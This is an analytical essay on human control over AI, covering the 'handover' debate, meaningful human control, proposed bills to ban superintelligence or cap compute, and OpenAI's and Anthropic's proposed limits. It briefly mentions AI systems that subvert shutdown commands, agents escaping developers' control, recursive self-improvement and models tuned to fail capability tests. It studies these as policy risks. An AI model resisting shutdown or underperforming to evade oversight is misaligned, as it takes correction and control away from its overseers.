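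Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took a similar position in an essay on X in November 2026. He wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). He also criticised as lazy thinking the belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is to build it safely.

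Wang wants technology that gives everyone more agency, and thinks the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to build it. But according to Kanchwala's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (2026), Wang does not say whether Meta is on that path. The essay therefore sets out an aim without committing Meta to anything.

Some people who build AI have already accepted that humans will hand over control to it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a big AI lab says that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but is much better than what he fears most, "that we might all die". His preference would be hard to fault if those were the only two possibilities, but Teslo objects that he is resigned to AI rule, as if someone else had already settled the question.

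Self-government allows a lot of delegation. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates and accept decisions they dislike, but they can change the bank's mandate or take the power back. The same test for AI is whether people could take a decision back if they wanted to. A government that let AI run its tax system might keep the legal right to take over again, yet find after twenty years that no official still knew how to do the work.

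### Correcting what nobody understands

To correct a system, people have to notice a mistake, know what would have been right and intervene in time. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made human control the first of four principles in November 2026, saying that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

Burnham's other principles are that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Its core principle is that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's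 *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He read from it to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that, if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's means of supervising it. It also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

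The institute's letter raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Each generation could be harder to check than the last, and people would have less time to check it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a slower version of this. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him imagining a time when "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People would then be unable to use their power, even though nobody had taken it from them.

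People can manage without understanding more often than this argument suggests. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see whether the patient slept and woke up. Wang describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as completed with the help of an "alien mind" that humans don't understand, but a computer can check the steps of a formal proof whoever wrote it.

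The argument is much stronger where results are hard to judge or arrive late. An economic policy may take ten years to fail. If an AI model designs its own successor, people might not discover a flaw in the original model until the successor is running.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology had outgrown traditional ethics, which dealt mainly with people living near one another at the same time. Modern technology can affect every later generation, and its power grows faster than our ability to foresee its effects. Jonas therefore proposed a new duty to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

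Jonas concluded from this that when people are unsure whether an innovation could ruin humanity's future, they should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He thought people may gamble with their own money, but not with the existence of others who have no say.

People who hand control to an AI system far more capable than they are might be unable to take it back, but if they wait, they can still hand it over later. Suppose a handover today has a 10% chance of ruining everything, and ten years of research would reduce that to 5%. Waiting is then better unless the delay loses more than about 5% of what people hope to gain. If the research would not reduce the risk, waiting would gain nothing, so the case for restraint depends on what people could learn in the meantime.

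Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also puts avoiding harm before speed. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that is "subordinate, controllable", mostly specialised in particular fields, and under "real restrictions on autonomy". He distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it with people's interests. A system that keeps improving itself would need both forever, and Suleyman has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee that.

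Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would accept less than the maximum capability in return for control. But one of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and feel supported, is hardly specialised. He also admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, so a company that restrained itself could lose to a less cautious competitor.

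Restraint can also do permanent harm. If AI could cure a disease ten years sooner, restraint would mean the deaths of people the earlier cure could have saved. Jonas would reply that such losses, however terrible, leave humanity able to continue. But his rule gives no guidance when both choices threaten humanity, as they would if a government believed that its own restraint would let a reckless rival build superintelligence first.

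### What would count as control?

Legislators have begun to name bills after human control, and OpenAI presents its proposed capability limits as a way to keep people in charge. But a person can sign off on every decision a machine makes without controlling any of them. Campaigners and diplomats faced this problem in the debate over autonomous weapons, and in about 2013 they began to call for "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

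The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour changes in response to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, is that its actions lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

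A hospital doctor might approve 200 AI recommendations an hour, or one every 18 seconds. One recommendation is for a painkiller that is dangerous with blood thinners. The system passes the tracking test here if it would recommend something else for a patient whose record shows a blood thinner. It should also adjust its recommendations for a patient who would accept a shorter life for fewer side effects. It fails if its developer trained it only to shorten hospital stays, because it then follows the hospital's reasons where the patient's should count.

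The doctor contributes little to tracking. Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations an hour, 4% of them are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. The doctor can check 20 cases an hour. If they pick these at random, they will find fewer than one of the eight errors on average.

Tracing probably fails as well. The doctor knows that patients will hold them responsible but can't know enough about the cases to deserve the blame. The developer may know the system's error rate but not these patients, and the manager who set the pace may understand neither. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact.

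The hospital could improve matters without making the doctor read all 200 cases. If the software marked its 20 lowest-confidence recommendations, and six of the eight errors were among them, the doctor could catch those six. The hospital could also name a senior doctor who had studied the system's failures, had the authority to switch it off and answered for the cases that nobody checked. That arrangement would satisfy tracing better than 200 signatures do, although a person would look at only a tenth of the decisions.

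The tracking and tracing conditions allow extensive automation, including systems that nobody watches while they run. They are also hard to measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no number of errors or seconds at which control stops being meaningful, so a regulator who adopted the conditions would have to choose one.

### Were people ever in control?

One objection is that people who demand human control are defending something they don't have. No one controls the world economy, and most citizens have almost no influence on their own government. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, tells people to stop "demanding the impossible". O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, gives the example of programmers, who are free to refuse AI coding tools. O'Shei expects those who do to lose their jobs to more productive colleagues.

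Approval buttons would not help those programmers, because the pressure on them comes from competition between workers and between firms. But people have limited markets before, for example by banning child labour and shortening the working week, which no single worker or factory owner could easily have done alone. They had the power to do this because employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI met those needs, people could lose that power. People's weak control over markets is therefore a reason to protect the control they still have.

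Other critics accept that people have some control but think they should give part of it up. According to Mills, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others reason that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping it from taking charge would be irrational and perhaps even wrong. For example, if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps people at the wheel would lead to more deaths.

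Suleyman's essay gives an example of the same problem. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published medical cases, while human doctors solved about 20%. If a doctor overruled the system every time they disagreed, the final score would be the doctor's 20%, so human control would mean about 65 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage because they worked without the books and colleagues they would normally consult. Still, a doctor with the final say would have to overrule the system rarely to do more good than harm.

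This reasoning works best where almost everyone agrees on what success means, as with preventing crashes or diagnosing disease. People disagree about how to divide a country's income and whether to admit more immigrants, so nobody can show that a machine decides these questions better. Someone has to choose the goal first, and a machine's accuracy does not give it the right to make that choice.

A more worrying objection is that "human control" can mean control by a few people. A dictator's army of obedient AI systems would be under human control in the ordinary sense, and possibly under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, since the systems would respond to the dictator's reasons and their actions would be traceable to him. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or to falsify a vote, and perfectly controllable AI would remove that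 protection by replacing them.

Suleyman wants AI to be "subordinate" but doesn't specify to whom, and someone would have to decide who counts as one of Burnham's bad actors. Burnham partly answers this by saying that elected governments should shape AI's future. Leo XIV goes further and asks for independent oversight and effective international institutions, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Both answers rest on the argument from self-government. The argument from correction doesn't need them, because a dictator can also correct a faulty machine.

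### The dispute over Anthropic

These disagreements became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. Its sources said many people at Anthropic think humanity should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for it. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

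Mills also collected Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to people. He also suggested one possible future economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. But Mills reports Amodei's view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

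Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Constantin (2026) explains in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei distinguishes governing from doing a task. He thinks handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", but has mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish.

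Amodei then attacked rival chief executives for repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin reports that Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans. But the rivals' stated positions are close to Amodei's. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

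Axios stood by its report. Accounts differ on how fully Amodei addressed the evidence. Castro writes that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he argued for democratic oversight, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Both can be right if he cited the remarks that supported him and left out the ones Mills had quoted.

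Most of those remarks fit Amodei's distinction, because they concern tasks such as research and safety-critical work. His remark about an economy in which AI distributes resources does not fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this only as one possibility, so it is weak evidence of what he wants. His denial also does not refute the claim about Anthropic's employees, who may disagree with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, bases much of the case against the company on more explicit statements by its other leaders.

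The distinction between tasks and governance may also be hard to maintain. A government could let AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then negotiate it with other governments' AI systems, and each step would look like a task. To apply Amodei's distinction, the government would need a rule for when to stop delegating.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any lab has such a rule. He argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence. If he is right, a developer can't promise both superintelligence and lasting human control. Nobody has proved that the two are incompatible, but Suleyman admits that he knows of no reassuring answer, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

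The people in this dispute agree most about recursive self-improvement. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of it without constraints, Burnham calls it a dangerous tipping point, and Amodei accepts that using AI too autonomously to build its successors may need limits. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and is already speeding up work on the company's next model.

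## What would legal limits on AI restrict, and would they hold?

Amodei, Wang and Burnham all see danger in AI building its own successors, but neither Britain nor the United States has a law against it. In 2026, legislators in Washington, London and Sacramento put forward four bills that would limit AI, and a campaign group drafted a fifth. Unlike a politician calling for human control, whoever drafts a bill has to decide what an inspector should measure, such as buildings, chips or what a model can do.

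### The five proposals

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release and local consent for new sites. The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the high-powered racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. The largest AI data centre has about fifty times that capacity. Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites, but finished ones could keep running.

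Sanders also moved to restrict AI systems themselves, not just the buildings that house them. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). All "advanced AI development" would have to pause until the department had rules in place. Sanders and Casar said that people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that a court dissolves them.

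The British proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September. It would ban superintelligence and restrict what it calls precursors, including research that AI systems carry out largely on their own.

The newest proposal is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A companion package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

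| Bill | What it restricts | Where it draws the line | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium (US) | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Use for AI at scale, or over 20 megawatts with AI-type equipment | Energy Department | In committee since March |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI development | Human-level performance on a broad range of tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | New federal department | Unveiled in September, not passed |
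| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence and its precursors | Ability to overcome the army, police, intelligence services or government | Home Secretary | Introduced in September without government support |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Share of compute used for self-improvement | A percentage that officials would review every quarter | Office of Emergency Services | Introduced on 7 December |

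The fifth proposal, the Limits to AI Act, comes from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, the group behind the model Steady State Economy Act. Kirsten Stade defends it in Resilience, arguing that AI agents have escaped their developers' control and that data centres consume energy and water and pollute the air. These concerns call for different limits, since capping energy use helps the environment much more than it improves safety.

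Most of these proposals have poor prospects. Any federal bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In September, Congress had no vote on AI regulation in sight (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and warned about competition from China (Saunders, 2026, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*). But opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, agrees with Sanders about them (Axios, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

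The British government will not back Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

California's bill probably has the best chance, since the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors. But Congress could override it. A bipartisan draft federal bill would block state laws on AI-model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), although nobody has formally introduced it.

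### Buildings, compute or capability?

Buildings are the easiest of these to limit, because inspectors can see them and utilities know how much power they use. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a review of eleven jurisdictions, finds that environmental rules already apply mostly to facilities and rarely to models.

An official who knows how much electricity a data centre uses still can't tell whether its owner is using it to answer homework questions or to train a system that can hack banks. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the owner could switch existing machines from answering questions to training such a system without building anything. The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". If the term covers replacing chips, compute at existing sites would stay roughly constant. If it doesn't, owners could get several times the compute from the same power by installing newer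 chips.

Limits on compute would target the danger more directly, because developers need huge amounts of compute to build the most capable models. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that compute is also much easier to control than software, which people can copy for almost nothing and send across any border. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

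California's bill goes further and covers how developers use their compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that they would report every month how they divide it between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and that outsiders would check the reports. These uses will be hard to separate. For example, an engineer might use a model to repair code that both customers and researchers depend on.

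A cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement would also let the amount grow with the developer's total compute. If California let a developer use 10% of its compute for self-improvement, and its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales of AI chips have, that 10% would be 15.6 times as much compute after three years. To keep the amount constant, officials would have to cut the permitted share by about a fifth every quarter. The bill would let them do so, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options.

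People fear what a system can do, so capability is the real target. It is the hardest of the three to define, and developers can measure it properly only once a model exists. ControlAI tries to solve this by restricting skills that would appear on the way to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.

The British bill is much broader than its title suggests. Anyone who sets out to materially improve an AI system's ability to break into computers could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company that trains AI to find security holes so that its clients can fix them might commit the offence, because good intentions are not a defence.

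The ban on automated AI research has the opposite weakness. It applies only if the AI system shapes the research and no person has approved its aims, designs or methods before each important stage. A company could comply by having someone approve every stage, like the doctor who signs 200 recommendations an hour. Elsewhere, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research has no such test.

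### Would the American ban cover today's models?

A system would be illegal if it met either half of Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence. The first half requires only human-level performance on a broad range of tasks, so whether today's models qualify depends on which humans they are compared with.

If the definition means the average person, the best models almost certainly qualify. By early 2026 they matched or beat the average person in doctoral-level science and competition mathematics, and they also write software and diagnose difficult medical cases. If it means experts, they qualify only in some fields. At OpenAI, for instance, people still set the research priorities. No current model equals the best human at everything. That standard is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but the definition doesn't require it.

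A court that read the ban literally could well decide that the strongest models on sale are illegal, and the new department would then have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors probably don't intend this, because they also propose a temporary pause, which would make little sense if the ban already covered everything at the frontier. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard than matching it.

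The same press release lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, so a developer would have to destroy such a model. According to the official summary, the department would only supervise the removal of that ability, so the developer would have to repair the model instead.

The second half, the ability to disempower humanity, describes the danger much more closely and would not restrict a brilliant but harmless mathematics program. But nobody can test for this ability directly. Officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a system can hack a network or copy itself, and decide how many of these a system must pass before they conclude that it could overthrow a government.

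The British definition has a similar aim. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the state's authorities. It doesn't require the system to act on its own, so a hacking tool that helped criminals escape the police might count if it did enough damage.

A legislature could make the first half of the American definition clearer by specifying the tasks, the people a system is compared with and the pass mark. For example, a system might meet the definition if it beat most professionals in 40 of 50 listed occupations. Developers would then know where the line was, but they could train a model to fail a few of the tests to stay below it.

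### How a fixed compute cap leaks

None of the four bills before legislators sets a maximum number of operations for training a model, although this is the simplest kind of compute cap. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^27 operations, roughly the size reported for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can still improve their methods. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, effective compute under the cap after *t* years is

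10^27 × g^t

If efficiency triples yearly, developers get the equivalent of 27 times the permitted compute after three years without breaking the law.

A threefold gain in efficiency per year is a reasonable estimate of the long-run rate. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their range was five to 14 months. Over three years, the gain would be sixfold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

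The more recent figure from O'Neill and colleagues is much higher. If the smallest model able to solve a hard problem halves in size every three months, the gain is 16-fold a year. But this measures the size of the finished model, not the compute used to train it. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so someone still has to build the large model first. I would therefore treat 16-fold as an upper estimate when assessing a cap on training.

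AI itself is now speeding up this research. Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because researchers also need ideas, experiments and computer time. If AI doubled the pace of progress, developers would make two years' gains in one, and efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. After three years, developers could do 729 times as much with the same computing power, instead of 27 times as much.

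Such numbers can understate a cap's effect because they leave out what would happen without one. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing about fourfold a year. A cap would stop that growth and leave only the gains from better methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over three years, with a cap | The same, without a cap | Delay caused by the cap |
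|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 1,728-fold | 20 months |
| 9-fold | 729-fold | about 47,000-fold | 14 months |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | about 262,000-fold | 12 months |

In the first case, developers would reach the 27-fold level in about 16 months without a cap and in three years with one, a delay of about 20 months. A fixed cap therefore slows AI development but does not stop it, and the delay is shorter when researchers improve their methods faster.

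The true delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A limit on a company's total compute would restrict those experiments, but a limit on the size of its largest training run would still let it run thousands of smaller ones.

### Moving abroad, splitting up and staying exempt

A developer can also avoid a cap by moving elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes data-centre builders crossing town, county and state borders in search of weaker rules. The British bill would allow the same between countries, because it does not make work done wholly outside the United Kingdom an offence. Researchers in London who designed a training run in Texas could still break the law if they did a substantial part of the work in Britain.

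The United States is better placed than Britain to stop developers from avoiding limits by moving abroad, since about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone there. The data-centre bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so a developer who moved abroad would struggle to take its chips or buy more American ones. Few countries are likely to pass laws that also require union jobs and a share in AI companies' wealth, so the ban would cover most of the world. The ban would hurt allies as well as rivals, which makes the bill harder to pass.

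A developer that doesn't relocate could divide its project among smaller sites. Fifty-five separate sites of 19 megawatts would have about as much power as the largest AI data centre today, and each would be below the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. Officials could still argue that the company was using them for AI at scale, but their success would depend on how a court read the phrase. If the law instead capped the compute used in training, a company might train a model up to the cap, call the result a new model and continue training. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the compute behind a model, including compute used to train any earlier model whose answers it learned from.

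California's bill has a more deliberate gap because, according to Focal News, it would apply only to the five fastest-moving labs, which Becker did not name. This would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but another lab could do the research and sell the results to one of the five.

Some companies might break the law and pay the fine. The British bill would fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the year before the offence, or £18 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so 10% of a year's revenue at that rate would be $560 million. A year later, the company took in that much in about three days. The bill also provides for imprisoning executives and destroying the model, which would be much harder to treat as business expenses. The American data-centre bill has no fines, though officials could inspect sites and refuse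 future permits.

### Lower caps, tracked chips and treaties

A government could offset efficiency gains by lowering the cap. If efficiency triples each year, the government has to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds each year to keep effective compute constant. A cap of 10^27 operations would fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years, slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

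After six years the cap would be about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. A developer could reach that with about 550 of the 16,000 chips Meta used for Llama, running for the same length of time and drawing just under a megawatt. Newer chips would need less power. The limit could stay legally in force, but inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, which more and more people could afford.

Some of the checking could be built into the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that reports its location, connects only to chips on an approved list, or stops after a licensed amount of calculation until a regulator permits more. The approved list would limit the size of a cluster even if nobody inspected the building. Chips already sold may lack these features. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those older chips would make up only about a sixth of the total after two years, but that could still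 be enough for a large training run. Their share would fall more slowly if the law also stopped companies from buying new chips.

Chip tracking does not limit improvements in algorithms. Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, propose a treaty that would limit the scale of training and restrict some kinds of AI research. The research restrictions would address algorithms directly, but research is far harder to detect than a data centre. The British bill's protections for whistle-blowers would help, since colleagues may be the only people who know about a forbidden experiment.

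A treaty would also help with developers who move abroad, and the British and American bans on superintelligence would both commit their governments to seek one. But a country that caps its own developers before a treaty is signed risks that rivals will use the time to catch up instead of signing. Johnson's warning about China is strongest here, although China's shortage of chips would keep it from catching up in compute quickly.

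Even a leaky cap may be worthwhile for someone who wants time to prepare. Twenty months would be enough to do a good deal of safety research or to set up the department that Sanders and Casar want. But if the cap applied only to training runs, companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers. If the government then lifted the cap after three years, and chip supplies had kept pace, developers could immediately start training runs 64 times as large, using methods that had improved over those three years. A moratorium on data centres would largely avoid that jump, because companies would have nowhere to install the extra chips. A government that capped only training would do better to raise the cap in steps.

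## Do the limits that developers propose bind them?

None of the bills to limit AI had become law by December 2026, so for now any limit on how capable American models become must come from the companies that build them. On 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a limit. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and Anthropic promised to wait two weeks before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

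### OpenAI's capability limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that a cautious company does not fall behind.

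Whether a limit set "relative to people" ever tightens depends partly on how people's abilities are measured. If the measure includes what people can do with AI tools, better AI would raise the limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict the next token during pretraining. For example, a model needs some grasp of the mathematics to predict the next line of a proof.

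To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. The model would get the same score if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

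OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, the average before the last step. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several scores. The other two columns below are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
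| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

In the last column, ten percentage points separate a 2022 chatbot from a system capable of groundbreaking mathematics. A regulator would therefore have to measure the score precisely, and nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

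Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on training compute: the perplexity score falls when researchers find a better way to pretrain a model, while a compute cap doesn't account for the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post making this point by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models independently.

### What the score misses

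Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another model gave the same text the same probability but split it into eight tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. O’Shei (2026) counts this against the proposal in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, but testers can easily make models with different tokenizers comparable by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

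The test text is harder to standardise. Computer code is full of repeated patterns, so models usually predict it better than they predict a novel. A model also scores well on text it saw during training, so the test text has to be secret or new. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of such text. A limit shared by several companies would need a text that none of them had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

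A bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, and OpenAI says that reasoning step by step doesn't lower the score. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and is far more capable, but their scores are similar, according to Mowshowitz. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

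Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a fixed limit on perplexity. He fitted a line to data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the limit, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

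The study's results were similar for web pages, code and other test text, but they may not apply to the most advanced models, which are closed. A real limit would also push developers to put more money into the later stages of training, so more than half of the progress might continue. Halving the pace would still slow progress far more than anything developers have accepted so far.

A company could also cheat by making its score worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice such a crude trick, but they might miss a model that was slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test.

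O'Shei objects that perplexity can't show "what an agent will do when handed an API key", a password that lets a program use an online service. This is a good reason not to treat a score as proof of safety, but a weaker objection to using the score to decide when a model needs more testing. Under OpenAI's second principle, a company whose model reached a certain score would have to show, through other tests, that people could monitor and control it.

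### A limit without a number

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, called their statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI when he runs one of the largest AI companies and could do something about it.

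The missing number matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the limit would bind. A log-perplexity limit of 0.80 would rule out models that OpenAI has already built. A limit of 0.70 might stop the company in 2027, when Pachocki thinks another wave of advances in pretraining could arrive. A limit of 0.50 might not bind for years.

Downes overstates the problem with a limit that can rise. Drug trials often start with a low dose and raise it once patients have tolerated the last one, but the dose is still limited at each stage. In a drug trial, however, people outside the company can refuse the next increase. OpenAI's proposal would work the same way only if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

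### Anthropic's speed limit

Anthropic's proposal includes numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

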